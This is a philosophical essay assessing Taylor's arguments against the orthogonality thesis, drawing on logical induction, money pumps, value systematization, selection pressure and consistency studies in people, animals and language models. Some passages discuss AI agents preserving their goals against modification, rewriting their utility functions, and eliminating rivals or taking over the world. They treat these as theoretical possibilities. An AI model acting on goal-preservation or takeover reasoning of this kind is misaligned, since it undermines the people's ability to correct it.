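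But a logical inductor never reaches its final prices, so an agent would have to act on its current ones. Taylor also says that researchers at MIRI tried for some time to find a Bayesian interpretation of logical induction, and failed. Success would have made it more plausible that someone could specify a fixed starting point, which the agent would only update as it learned logical facts. Such a starting point may still exist, but a defender can so far describe it only as whatever the algorithm would eventually produce.

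### From prices to utilities

So far, all the prices are for mathematical claims, and an agent can change its mind about those without changing what it wants. To connect the prices with values, Taylor imagines adding symbols for utility to the inductor's language. She expects the inductor's judgements about the utility of different outcomes to become more consistent and plausible over time.

A logical inductor can estimate an unknown number between 0 and 1 from the prices of claims about it. Suppose it prices "the utility of this outcome is above 0" at $1, "above ¼" at 80 cents, "above ½" at 40 cents and "above ¾" at 20 cents. Its rough estimate of the utility is the average of these prices, 0.6. Garrabrant and colleagues show that such estimates become more precise and eventually converge.

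Whether a change in estimated utility means a change in goals depends on how the utility symbol gets its meaning. Suppose an engineer defines a machine's utility as the weight a bridge can bear. As the machine works through the equations, it may raise its estimate for one design and lower it for another. Its goal is still a strong bridge, so only its beliefs have changed, which is consistent with Bostrom's thesis.

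Taylor has a better case if the definition is incomplete. Suppose the engineer says only that a day at the seaside has a utility of 0.9 and a day in traffic has a utility of 0.1. The axioms don't determine the utility of a day in traffic at the seaside. The inductor will still have prices for claims about it, and will adjust them to fit its other prices and any patterns it finds. Two inductors could reach different answers without either making a mistake, since there was no fact for them to discover. A machine that learns its goal from examples may be in roughly this position.

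The theory only weakly supports Taylor's view that these judgements would become more plausible. If a claim is consistent with the axioms, its final price is at least C × 2^−k dollars, where C is a positive constant and k is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the claim. Simpler claims about utility therefore have a higher minimum price, but a complicated claim can also have a high price.

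The step from prices to values also requires the utility symbol to guide an agent's actions. A logical inductor only sets prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions. The symbol doesn't give the machine a goal until something acts on the inductor's estimates. Someone would have to specify an agent that used those estimates to choose, and show that the results about prices still held when the agent's choices affected the world.

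Even then, the changes in its utilities wouldn't be the move towards the VNM axioms that Taylor describes in her main argument. Suppose the agent ranks lotteries with known probabilities by averaging its current utility estimates. Its preferences between those lotteries satisfy all four axioms on any day, however foolish the estimates are, because the estimates serve as a utility function. Further reasoning could make its utilities more consistent with each other and change what it pursues, but the agent would already have a utility function.

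Taylor would also have to show that the model applies to agents of different intelligence. The theorems describe one inductor as it spends more time thinking, whereas strong orthogonality compares possible agents. A defender could accept that this inductor's utilities change and still maintain that another, equally intelligent agent could have a complete definition of its goal from the start. To refute that, Taylor would need to show that such definitions are unavailable or unusually hard to obtain for most goals, which logical induction doesn't show.

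## The argument that coherent preferences come with intelligence

Taylor's main argument against orthogonality doesn't depend on logical induction. It starts from the computational cost of obeying the VNM axioms and the threat of money pumps, and it has five steps:

1. Obeying the axioms in a complex environment takes more computation than an unintelligent agent can afford, so the preferences of such agents tend to be far from coherent.
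2. Others can money-pump an agent that breaks the axioms, so the preferences of very intelligent agents tend to be close to coherent.
3. The form of an agent's preferences therefore depends on its intelligence.
4. This makes it awkward to combine low intelligence with coherent preferences, or high intelligence with incoherent ones, so strong orthogonality is false.
5. Incoherent preferences also limit how intelligent an agent can be, so weak orthogonality is doubtful.

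Taylor is arguing partly against a common defence of orthogonality, which is that expected utility theory allows an agent to have any utility function. She thinks this defence assumes what it should prove. An agent that maximises expected utility in a complex environment must already be extremely intelligent, so we can't infer anything about less intelligent agents from its freedom to have any utility function. Someone who defends orthogonality at all levels of intelligence has to explain what those agents' final goals are.

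### Coherence on a small budget

Even a thermostat can have coherent preferences. Suppose a thermostat is given the probability that each of two boilers will break down, and it picks the boiler with the higher expected number of hours between 19 and 21 degrees. This takes a few multiplications and a comparison, and the thermostat's preferences between lotteries over hours satisfy all four axioms. Like the agent that always prefers the heavier prize, it has a utility function but very little intelligence.

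Taylor could accept this example, since she says only that unintelligent agents tend to be incoherent in complex environments. The controller avoids that complexity because its preferences depend on a single number, so it is indifferent between a warm house and a warm house with a flooded kitchen. People usually want things whose values depend on one another, like the ingredients for a week's meals, and an agent with little computing power can't always choose coherently among those.

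A more accurate version of her first step is that weak agents can be coherent only about goals that are easy to pursue. In one way this is worse for orthogonality than the original, because it makes what an agent can coherently want depend on its intelligence. But the strong form in *Orthogonality Thesis* allows for this by setting aside the computational difficulty of the goal itself.

The article's thought experiment about payment shows how the allowance works. Suppose an alien pays a small robot for every good week of meals it plans. The robot can't search all the combinations, so it often misses the best plan and sometimes chooses inconsistently. A second robot with the same computer wants good meals for their own sake. If it scores meals by the alien's formula, it will make the same mistakes. Its incoherence comes from the difficulty of planning meals, which the strong form already allows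 for.

The comparison is less convincing if the second robot has no formula. The paid robot wants money, and amounts of money are easy to rank. Its errors are about how to earn it. A robot with only learned reactions to food might have no consistent standard by which its choices could count as errors. To refute strong orthogonality this way, Taylor would need to show that a weak agent can't store or can't use a scoring rule for most goals. The delivery program that chooses among routes using rough estimates of their lengths suggests that some weak agents can do both.

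### Exploitation needs an exploiter

The second step of Taylor's argument relies on money pumps, which need somebody to operate them. A man might decide every evening to save his money and every morning to spend it. A bank with no competitors could charge him each evening to lock the money away and each morning to release it. But if many banks competed for his business, they could undercut one another until the fee barely covered the cost of the service.

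Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that competition protects a broad class of consumers from money pumps. The consumers in their model can have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, and any preferences that are separable over time, meaning that what they consume on one day doesn't affect how much they value consumption on another. In competitive equilibrium, none of them makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, though a monopolist could exploit some of them. The result doesn't cover every kind of inconsistency, and an AI may not have many trading partners. If it depended on a single supplier of computing power, that supplier could exploit it in much the same way as a monopolist.

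Intelligence also helps an agent foresee offers and follow protective rules such as Thornley's. Coherence may therefore become less necessary as an agent becomes more intelligent, even though it also becomes easier to achieve.

A more intelligent agent may also have more preferences to keep consistent, because it notices more options and more consequences. Suppose an agent could choose coherently only by examining every combination of its yes-or-no decisions. Each extra decision would double the work, so a millionfold increase in computing power would let it handle only about 20 more decisions. If its new abilities led it to consider 200 more, it would end up further from coherence. Better methods than checking every combination would help with many goals. For others, Camara's trilemma implies that an agent with limited time may do better by its own standards if it breaks the axioms.

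Money pumps can still create strong reasons to fix some of an agent's preferences. If a trading program makes ten million trades a day and loses a cent on each, it loses $100,000 a day, and its owners will want to find the cycle responsible. They have much less reason to look for cycles among options that the program will never meet. Taylor's second step is therefore most plausible for choices that recur, involve high stakes or attract skilled opponents. An agent could become very intelligent while many of its other preferences remain incoherent.

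### Form and content

Even if both steps were true, they would concern the form of an agent's preferences, such as whether those preferences contain cycles. The axioms put almost no limits on what the agent prefers, which is one of Taylor's reasons for rejecting diagonality.

Form relates to content a bit as grammar relates to meaning. People learning English make fewer grammatical mistakes as they improve, but this doesn't affect whether they like the sea. A fluent speaker can say she loves it or hates it, but a beginner who knows two hundred words can't express some opinions at all, and listeners may not be able to tell which of two things a garbled sentence means. Taylor's argument is stronger if unintelligent agents are like this beginner, with preferences too confused to count as one goal or another, than if they have clear goals and pursue them clumsily.

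Bostrom counts planning as part of intelligence, and an agent that pays $60 to end up with the contract it started with is arguably bad at planning. If intelligence in this sense partly consists of coherence, we should expect the two to go together, and their correlation is no evidence about which goals intelligent agents have.

But an agent can also be incoherent without being bad at prediction or planning. The scholar might foresee all of the dean's offers and still have cyclic preferences. Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence may lack full means-ends rationality in some domains, so he seems to allow for brilliant agents with somewhat incoherent preferences. Taylor doubts that a very intelligent agent could have preferences that are far from coherent, so she and Bostrom may really disagree here. Her evidence is the threat of money pumps, which depends on the agent's surroundings. A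 brilliant agent with cyclic preferences would be at little risk from them on an island with nobody to trade with.

A defender of weak orthogonality can also deny that cyclic preferences amount to a goal. Weak orthogonality concerns only goals that some agent could achieve, which excludes having a number of apples that is both even and odd. Cyclic preferences are similar, since the scholar prefers another contract to each one and so none would satisfy her. If great intelligence ruled out such preferences, it would not rule out any goal. This reply does not cover strict priorities and preferential gaps, because an agent with them can have a clear goal. But such an agent can also avoid forced losses, so money pumps give little reason to think these preferences would limit its intelligence.

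### Mending a cycle

Taylor can reply that form and content aren't so easy to separate, because an agent that repairs its preferences changes what it prefers. The scholar, like the coffee drinker, can remove the cycle from her preferences in three ways.

The scholar's contracts are a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Suppose she tries to put a fixed price on each promotion. Because she prefers A to B, promotion from associate to full professor must be worth more than $500 to her. Because she prefers B to C, promotion from assistant to associate professor must also be worth more than $500. But because she prefers C to A, the two promotions together must be worth less than $1,000, which is impossible. She can escape the contradiction by reversing any one of the three preferences:

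| Preference she reverses | New ranking | Value of promotion to associate | Value of promotion to full |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | More than $500 | More than $500 |
| A over B | B, C, A | More than $500 | Less than $500 |
| B over C | C, A, B | Less than $500 | More than $500 |

If she reverses either of the last two preferences, the promotions together are still worth less than $1,000 to her. So how much she values a title depends on which preference she reverses.

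The axioms and the threat of a money pump don't favour any of these rankings over the others, since all three are consistent and would stop the dean. She could choose by some other rule, such as giving up her weakest preference. Suppose she would pay up to $100 to exchange B for A, $80 to exchange C for B, and $30 to exchange A for C. She would then give up her preference for C over A and rank the contracts A, B, C.

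Another rule is to reverse as few preferences as possible, but it doesn't distinguish between the three repairs. When there are more options, the two rules can conflict. A strong preference might belong to two cycles, each of which also contains a weak preference. She could then break both cycles by reversing either the strong preference or the two weak ones. Finding the smallest set of preferences to reverse is NP-hard, so an agent with many options may not be able to follow this rule exactly.

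Her history could also determine which ranking she ends up with. Suppose the dean leads her round the cycle and she learns to refuse any swap that would return her to her first contract. If she started with A, she will move to C and then to B, and refuse to go back to A. She now acts as if she ranked the contracts B, C, A. Starting with B would have given her the ranking C, A, B, and starting with C would have given her A, B, C. Two equally intelligent scholars with the same initial preferences could therefore both become coherent but want different things, only because they started with different contracts.

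This example fits Taylor's view that goals can change as agents become more intelligent without converging. It challenges Bostrom's thesis less, because the thesis compares possible agents rather than following one agent over time. An engineer who wanted a machine with the ranking C, A, B could give it that ranking from the start. The example is more worrying for someone who trains a machine with inconsistent goals and tries to predict what it will want once it becomes more capable. They could know that it will be coherent without knowing which of the three rankings it will have.

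### Reasons to reform

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, doubts that a money pump gives an agent any reason to mend its preferences. When the dean has led the scholar round the cycle, the scholar has the same contract as before and $60 less, which she dislikes. But she got there through three swaps, each of which she considered worth more than its $20 fee. The loss of $60 is bad according to one of her comparisons and worthwhile according to three others. Grace asks why an agent in this position should change its preferences because of the first comparison and ignore the other three.

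She also argues that a small inconsistency can spread. Suppose a man is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. He is willing to trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, which loses him a dollar. By repeating this he can lose all his money, so in effect he is indifferent between all sums of money. If he also considers a loaf of bread worth $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples to him, so his valuation of bread is inconsistent too. Grace compares this with logic, where every statement follows from a contradiction. If the man implicitly values everything equally, becoming more coherent is no better by his standards than becoming less coherent.

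Grace isn't sure that all inconsistency spreads like this, and she notes that slightly inconsistent people don't regard themselves as indifferent between everything. People seem to her to become more coherent over time, and she wants an explanation that would also apply to an alien mind.

One possible answer is that an agent may trust some of its comparisons more than others. The man with the apples may be certain that $2 is better than $1 but much less certain what an apple is worth, which gives him a reason to change his view of apples. This answer works only if the agent already has some stable preferences to correct the others with. Another possible answer is that if engineers discard trading programs that lose money, the remaining programs will tend to avoid costly cycles, whether or not any program had a reason to change.

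Other pressures work against reform, including agents' tendency to protect their final goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. He considers this even more fundamental than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy as long as some copy continues to pursue its goals.

In the scholar's case, goal-content integrity counts against all three repairs. She now prefers C to A. If she adopts the ranking A, B, C, her future self will refuse to swap A for C, which she now regards as an improvement, and might pay to avoid the swap. Each of the other repairs would sacrifice a different preference. She has to weigh this against what the cycle would cost her, and if she rarely meets a dean, she may prefer to keep her cyclic preferences.

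Bostrom lists inconsistency among the reasons people might want to modify their final goals, but people also change their goals willingly for other reasons. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, predicting that she will come to love the child for its own sake. She may want to become a person who cares about someone in that way, or she may want the experience of being a parent, which brings the change with it. In either case, an existing goal explains why she accepts a new one.

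Goal-content integrity also makes it less clear that greater intelligence would lead to more changes in values. A weak agent might not foresee how learning or reflection would change its goals, or know how to prevent those changes, whereas a very intelligent agent could foresee and prevent them. An agent's goals might therefore change a lot while it was becoming intelligent and very little afterwards.

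However, an intelligent agent may serve its goals best by changing them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might modify its utility function to become better at bargaining, making promises and resisting blackmail. Suppose a paperclip-maker's rivals could threaten to destroy its factories unless it hands over some steel. If it gives itself a desire to punish blackmailers whatever the consequences, and lets its rivals see this, they have less reason to threaten it. It may then end up with more paperclips than if it had kept caring only about paperclips.

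Miller and colleagues think this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, because an agent's intelligence would influence which changes it made. They suggest that agents in highly competitive environments might converge on nearly the same utility function, one that is good for influencing others. This would change what the agents want as well as the form of their preferences, so it challenges orthogonality more directly than the argument from the axioms does. It requires rivals who are worth impressing and who can at least partly inspect each other's goals. Even then, agents with other goals would remain possible.

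### Values that become systematic

An agent might also become more coherent by replacing its values with simpler ones. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) defines this process as learning to represent earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to how physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is a person with ordinary moral intuitions who becomes a utilitarian and cares mainly about maximising welfare. She may once have valued honesty for its own sake, but now she values it only as a means to welfare and lies when lying is useful.

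According to Ngo, systematising involves a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, which means preserving existing values and goals. For example, ranking the scholar's contracts by salary alone (C, B, A) is simple but reverses two of her three preferences. Ranking them by title alone (A, B, C) is just as simple and reverses only one, so she might decide that she cares only about titles. But this broader value would also apply to jobs she hadn't considered. She would have to prefer a full professorship at $1,000 to an assistant professorship at $6,000, which her earlier self would probably have found absurd.

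A commenter on *Value systematization* asks why anyone who cared about three things would rewrite herself to care about a fourth that summarised them. She could use the summary to make quick decisions and check from time to time that it still served the original three. Someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute will still want this after she learns what the rest of the machine is for. On this view, people who drift from their original values towards the summary have forgotten that it was only a means of serving those values.

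Ngo replies that many values are too vague to preserve in this way. A person who values honesty may not have decided what counts as lying, or how to choose when honesty conflicts with another of her values. A broader value can settle these questions, but it may also change her idea of honesty. The commenter thinks she could follow whichever value is stronger at the time, as if adding two utility functions together. Ngo doubts that moral rules work like this. A person may believe that it is right to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, that it is wrong to push a man in front of it, and that it makes no moral difference whether one uses a lever or one's hands. To resolve this conflict, she would need to rethink at least one of these beliefs, not just compare how strongly she holds them.

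This explanation works best for agents with vague values, which people have and machines that learn from examples may have. It is less persuasive for an agent that already has a precise goal, like the person with the gear. Ngo's process therefore gives some support to Taylor's claim that thinking changes values, but it does not show that every kind of goal would change.

Ngo accepts that his account is speculative. Most of his human examples are moral, and he notes that people rarely feel a need to systematise their taste in food. He expects advanced AI to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more room for complicated values than human brains do. He also describes how values could become narrower. An AI might learn to value acquiring resources, then be trained further in settings where money is the only resource. If "acquire money" is the simpler value, the broader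 one may disappear. So a pressure towards simple values might make an agent's goals broader or narrower, depending on its experience.

### New concepts and symmetries

Taylor also argues that more intelligent agents tend to replace their picture of the world with a more accurate one, and that a goal stated in terms of the old picture may have no exact equivalent in the new one. Suppose a machine's goal is for two bells on distant planets to ring at the same time. When it learns relativity, it discovers that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether the bells rang together. Its original goal doesn't specify an observer, so the machine has to decide whose measurements count.

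As with the scholar's cycle, the goal can be repaired in several ways, and there is no obvious fact about which is correct. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating goals into new concepts, and says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found one. A defender of strong orthogonality can answer that a machine paid to ring the bells together would have to interpret its contract in the same way. They can also point out that some possible agents start with better concepts and never need to translate their goals.

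In her argument from symmetries, Taylor says that people who have thought more about certain philosophical questions are more likely to accept some counterintuitive conclusions, such as that a perfect upload of a person's mind would be conscious, or that people are far too cautious about betting. She suggests that thinking leads people to notice similarities between cases and adjust their values to treat them alike. This is fairly weak evidence about intelligent agents in general. The people who think about such questions may be those who already liked tidy theories, and they all started with human values. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have fewer intuitions to reconcile.

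### Selection for intelligence

Competition might favour some goals even if reflection did not. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an early version of this argument, claims that an AI that didn't waste resources on paperclips would eventually displace one that did. It compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a while, but any small disturbance can knock it over, and it won't stand up again by itself.

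A small waste of resources can add up. Suppose a paperclip-maker and its rival both grow by 10% a year, but the paperclip-maker first uses 1% of its resources to make paperclips each year. After 100 years, it will be about 37% of its rival's size, and after 500 years it will be less than 1%. But a patient paperclip-maker could avoid this by making no paperclips until the competition was over. Until then it would behave exactly like its rival, so selection would not favor either one.

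The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives another reason to expect that agents that seek intelligence only as a means will eventually lose to agents that value intelligence itself. It argues that intelligence helps an agent adapt to any surroundings, whereas a claw or a shell is useful only in particular ones. Evolution also tends to turn useful means into things that organisms want for their own sake. As evidence, the essay cites space flight and abstract mathematics. Evolution gave people urges to explore and to gain status, and intelligence directed these urges toward pursuits far removed from their original purposes.

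This evidence also fits other explanations. People who build rockets may still want status, and may have found a more elaborate way to get it. Even if their final goals have changed, humans are a single species whose goals were never as precise as making paperclips.

One commenter objects that simple agents can be very successful, as ants are. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt useful features from each other, huge numbers of them might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The essay's author replies that ants aren't competing with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. Another commenter points out that thinking uses energy. Greater intelligence makes up for the energy it uses when it reveals new sources of energy, but these may eventually run out. The best competitor might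 then be a swarm of space probes with just enough intelligence to spread. Taylor, who took part in the discussion, replies that intelligence has benefits as well as drawbacks, and that a fleet of probes with a bad military strategy could lose to one with a better strategy.

The essay also says it is hard to believe that an agent could be thoughtful enough to take over the world without noticing that its goal was an accident of training. A critic answers that the agent could notice this and not care. People know that many of their values evolved because they aided reproduction, and they still hold those values. The essay gives reasons why competition might eliminate an accidental goal, but it doesn't explain why an agent would reject a goal merely because of where it came from.

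Another critic makes a more basic objection, that strong orthogonality was never a claim about competition. He says it concerns how hard it would be for someone who deeply understands intelligence to design a mind with a given goal, in a universe without rivals. He considers it obvious that competition makes some goals more common than others, but he is less sure that strong orthogonality holds for every goal. One possible exception he gives is filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. This is easy to describe, but a mind that could do it might be much harder to build. One could object that half of the example is a belief, and that Bostrom never claimed that beliefs are independent of intelligence.

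Selection could also stop if one agent eliminated all its rivals early. The essay argues that such an agent would still face hard problems, such as repairing itself and controlling its descendants, and would have to keep becoming more intelligent or fall apart. Rome and the British Empire dominated large areas and then declined, but they depended on people who died, disagreed with each other and had to teach their values to the next generation. A machine that could copy its goals exactly into its successors would not have these weaknesses, so the decline of empires is weak evidence about how long its goals would last.

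## Consistency of choice in people and animals

If coherence comes with intelligence, as Taylor argues, more capable minds should choose more consistently. Economists have tested whether people choose consistently when prices and budgets vary, and biologists have looked for similar inconsistencies in monkeys, birds and ants. Most of these tests check for transitivity or something close to it, not the full set of VNM axioms.

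### Reading preferences from purchases

Suppose a woman has $10 to spend on fruit each day. On Monday, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $8 on Monday, so she seems to have preferred the basket with more apples then. But Monday's basket would have cost only $8 on Tuesday, when she chose the one with more pears. If more fruit is always better and her tastes didn't change overnight, no utility function fits both purchases.

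She violates the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which rules out contradictions like hers, including those that run through a long chain of purchases. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits the record.

Most people break GARP at least slightly if they make enough choices, so economists also measure how badly they break it. Afriat's index does this by shrinking the budgets. If we count only baskets that cost less than 80% of what the woman spent, neither basket counts as an alternative to the other, and the contradiction disappears. The contradiction remains at any higher percentage, so her index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. A trader with access to both days' prices could buy each basket for $8 and sell it to her for $10, making $4 in total.

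A low score doesn't prove that someone has cyclic preferences. If the woman has a preferential gap between the two baskets that an extra $2 doesn't remove, she might buy either basket on either day. Someone with a high score might still violate the VNM axioms, because GARP doesn't require independence.

### A survey of Dutch households

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues tested 1,182 adults from a representative Dutch online panel. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one by choosing a position on a sloping line. The slope, which changed from round to round, set how many red points they had to give up for each extra blue one. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, each participant received €0.25 a point for one randomly chosen round.

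The average index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 in Choi and colleagues' simulation of 25,000 people who chose at random. About 23% of the real participants never broke GARP. Participants with the most education averaged 0.899 and those with the least averaged 0.863. The gap between the youngest and oldest participants was about twice as large, with averages of 0.920 for people under 35 and 0.843 for people 65 and over.

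Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, those whose financial manager scored one standard deviation higher for consistency also had 15 to 19% more wealth on average. This figure hardly changed when Choi and colleagues accounted for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. They conclude that the test measures a general ability to make good decisions. They may be right, but a survey like this can't exclude every other explanation.

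The survey's evidence about intelligence itself is weaker. A group of 467 participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.193 with Afriat's index, so they account for less than 4% of the variation in consistency. Education could affect consistency without making people more intelligent, for instance by teaching them to read graphs. Some older participants may have been less consistent because they struggled with the mouse. Attention could also matter, although people who took longer over their choices were not more consistent.

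A person can also get a perfect score with almost no thought. Someone who puts every point into the blue account always satisfies GARP, even in rounds where red points are cheaper and just as likely to count. Twenty-nine participants did almost exactly this with one account or the other. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's record, with the accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell to 0.733. Even this stricter test gives a perfect score to someone who always puts equal amounts in both accounts and who, like the thermostat, is coherent only because the rule is simple.

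Another team had given some of the same people a different task and estimated how often each person chose at random. Among the 624 people who did both tasks, this estimate and Afriat's index agreed only slightly (a correlation of 0.178). Some disagreement is expected because the methods differ in many ways, but this weak agreement makes it harder to treat consistency as one trait that rises with intelligence.

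### Ability and mistakes

Several experiments have found that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. If this relationship is real, intelligence is related to what people want as well as to how consistently they pursue it. But Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, argue that the apparent relationship may come from mistakes in people's choices.

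In one experiment, adults from the general Danish population made ten choices between two coin tosses. The safer toss always paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The riskier one paid either 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rose from 60 crowns in the first choice to 220 in the last. A woman who cares only about average winnings should take the safe toss in the first two choices and the risky one in the other eight. If she chooses at random a fifth of the time, she will make 2.6 safe choices on average and look more cautious than she is, because she can mistakenly pick the safe toss in eight choices but the risky one in only two.

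A second list had different prizes, so a moderately cautious person should take the safe toss in most rows. On this list, random mistakes make people look bolder than they are. If less able people differ only in making more mistakes, they should seem more cautious than others on the first list and less cautious on the second.

The results fit this prediction. People who did better on a test of visual puzzles made slightly fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.073) and slightly more on the second (0.114). Andersson and colleagues then combined the lists in a model that allowed some people to make more mistakes than others. Cognitive ability was related to the number of mistakes but not to risk aversion.

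This supports Taylor's view that more intelligent agents choose more consistently, at least within the range of human ability. But it is also consistent with orthogonality, since the more able Danes wanted much the same things as the less able ones and made fewer errors in getting them. A person can have a stable goal and still sometimes choose the wrong option, like the delivery program with rough estimates of distance, so the study doesn't show that the less able participants had less coherent goals.

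### Why simpler minds might be more consistent

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that animals with simpler minds can follow the axioms more easily. He cited many studies in which people break the axioms, and others in which animals largely satisfy them. He attributed some of people's inconsistency to abilities that other animals mostly lack.

One of these is sensitivity to context. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Adding an apple changes his choice between taking an apple and taking nothing, which breaks a common rule of consistency. An animal that cared only about eating apples would take one either way.

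People also care about what their actions symbolise, and they have preferences about their own preferences. A man may want a cigarette and also want not to want one, a conflict that an animal without preferences about its own desires doesn't have. If he acts on the second desire only some of the time, his choices will look inconsistent.

If Stanovich is right, coherence could fall as minds become more complex. But the guest, like Broome's man who stays at home, is consistent if we count taking the last apple as a different outcome from taking one of several. Redescribing the options helps less with the smoker, who may really be undecided about what he wants. His case fits the earlier point that a more capable agent may have more preferences to reconcile.

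### Ants, birds and monkeys

The animal experiments don't show a simple relationship in either direction. Some of the most consistent choosers are ant colonies looking for a new nest. One common test is to add a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. The decoy shouldn't affect how an agent chooses between the better options, but it often does. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports earlier findings that decoys affect individual ants but not colonies, and that having too many options also harms only individuals' choices. (The same study notes that individuals beat colonies on an easy perceptual task and lost to them on a hard one.)

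A colony can choose well without any ant comparing nests. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* models ants that recruit others to a nest if it is good enough and otherwise keep searching. An ant that never compares nests can't be misled by a comparison with a decoy. Colonies can still consider several features of a nest at once. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes research in which they sometimes appeared to weigh and add the features, which is difficult even for people.

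This supports Stanovich's view that consistency doesn't require a sophisticated mind. But a single ant, though also simple, is less consistent than its colony. Even slime moulds, which have no brains, compare options, and *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* lists inconsistent choice among the drawbacks of comparing them. In these cases, the way an agent chooses seems to matter more for consistency than how intelligent it is.

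Biologists have also reported inconsistent choices by foraging birds, including jays and hummingbirds. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, warn that some such reports may be misleading. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but a bird has to learn about them by trying them, which can change how hungry it is. Suppose birds that train with a poor third feeder end up hungrier than birds that train with only the two better ones. If the two groups then choose differently between the better feeders, the reason may be their difference in hunger. This could explain some of the reported inconsistencies, though not necessarily all.

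An animal may even do best by choosing in a cycle. Arkes and colleagues describe a model in which an animal has to avoid both starvation and predators during the winter. Patch A is safe but provides only just enough food on average. Patches B and C carry a tiny risk of death, and B provides slightly more food than A while C provides much more. For a wide range of energy reserves, the animal's best choices are B over A, C over B, and A over C. If the animal can fall back on C when its reserves run low, it can stay at A for now, but if its only fallback is B, it has to start building up reserves sooner. Feeding at A with C available is in effect a different option from feeding at A with B available, so the cycle disappears if we describe the options more fully.

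Motivation can affect consistency too. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between pairs of foods such as apple, sweet potato and white bread. They chose more consistently when hungry, and one monkey's choices formed several cycles when she was full. Hunger presumably doesn't make a monkey more intelligent, but she may pay more attention when she wants the food, or have clearer preferences. The same could be true of people, so a difference in consistency between two groups may reflect how much they cared about the task.

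### Do inconsistent people lose money?

Taylor's argument also depends on inconsistency harming agents enough to push them towards coherence. Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence that it harms people at all. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and transitivity showed that anyone had continually exploited a real person with cyclic preferences. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Those who replied suggested ten studies. Only one seemed worth a closer look, and it used hypothetical bets.

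They point out that a lack of evidence of costs isn't evidence that there are none. Many researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to need testing. The Dutch survey links inconsistency to less wealth, but it doesn't show that anyone lost money through a cycle of trades. Inconsistent people might have less because they also make other bad decisions.

In a few experiments, researchers have deliberately exploited people using what psychologists call preference reversals. Suppose a man prefers a ticket with a high chance of a small prize to one with a low chance of a large prize, but values the first at $3 and the second at $5. A dealer can sell him the second ticket for $5, swap it for the first, which he prefers, and buy that back for $3, leaving him $2 poorer and without a ticket.

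Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on such reversals and the rule they violate, but only four tested whether people lost money through them. In one, reversals fell from a third of choices to fewer than 5% after nine rounds of exploitation. In another, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped making reversals after three rounds. In a third, exploitation made reversals 39% less costly on average but no less frequent.

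These experiments give Taylor's second premise some support, because people who lost money usually became more consistent. But learning this took only a few losses and no exceptional intelligence, and what they learned may apply only to similar bets. Experience had less reliable effects when nobody was exploiting people's inconsistency. In one market experiment, the usual reversals disappeared but the opposite kind became more common. Using real money instead of imaginary prizes often reduced reversals, which again suggests that motivation matters.

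Inconsistency doesn't always go with worse results. In a study of more than 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those who didn't. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied beliefs instead, asking 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. Consistency and accuracy were uncorrelated, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. Bostrom counts skill at prediction as part of intelligence, so this is a small piece of evidence that people can predict better without being more coherent, at least on one medical question.

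## Consistency of preferences in language models

Language models are in some ways better subjects than people or monkeys for testing whether coherence comes with intelligence. An experimenter can ask a model the same question a thousand times without fatigue or hunger affecting its answers, and developers often release families of models that differ mainly in size. But a model's stated preferences may have little to do with how it would act.

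### From forced choices to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They tested 18 open models, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

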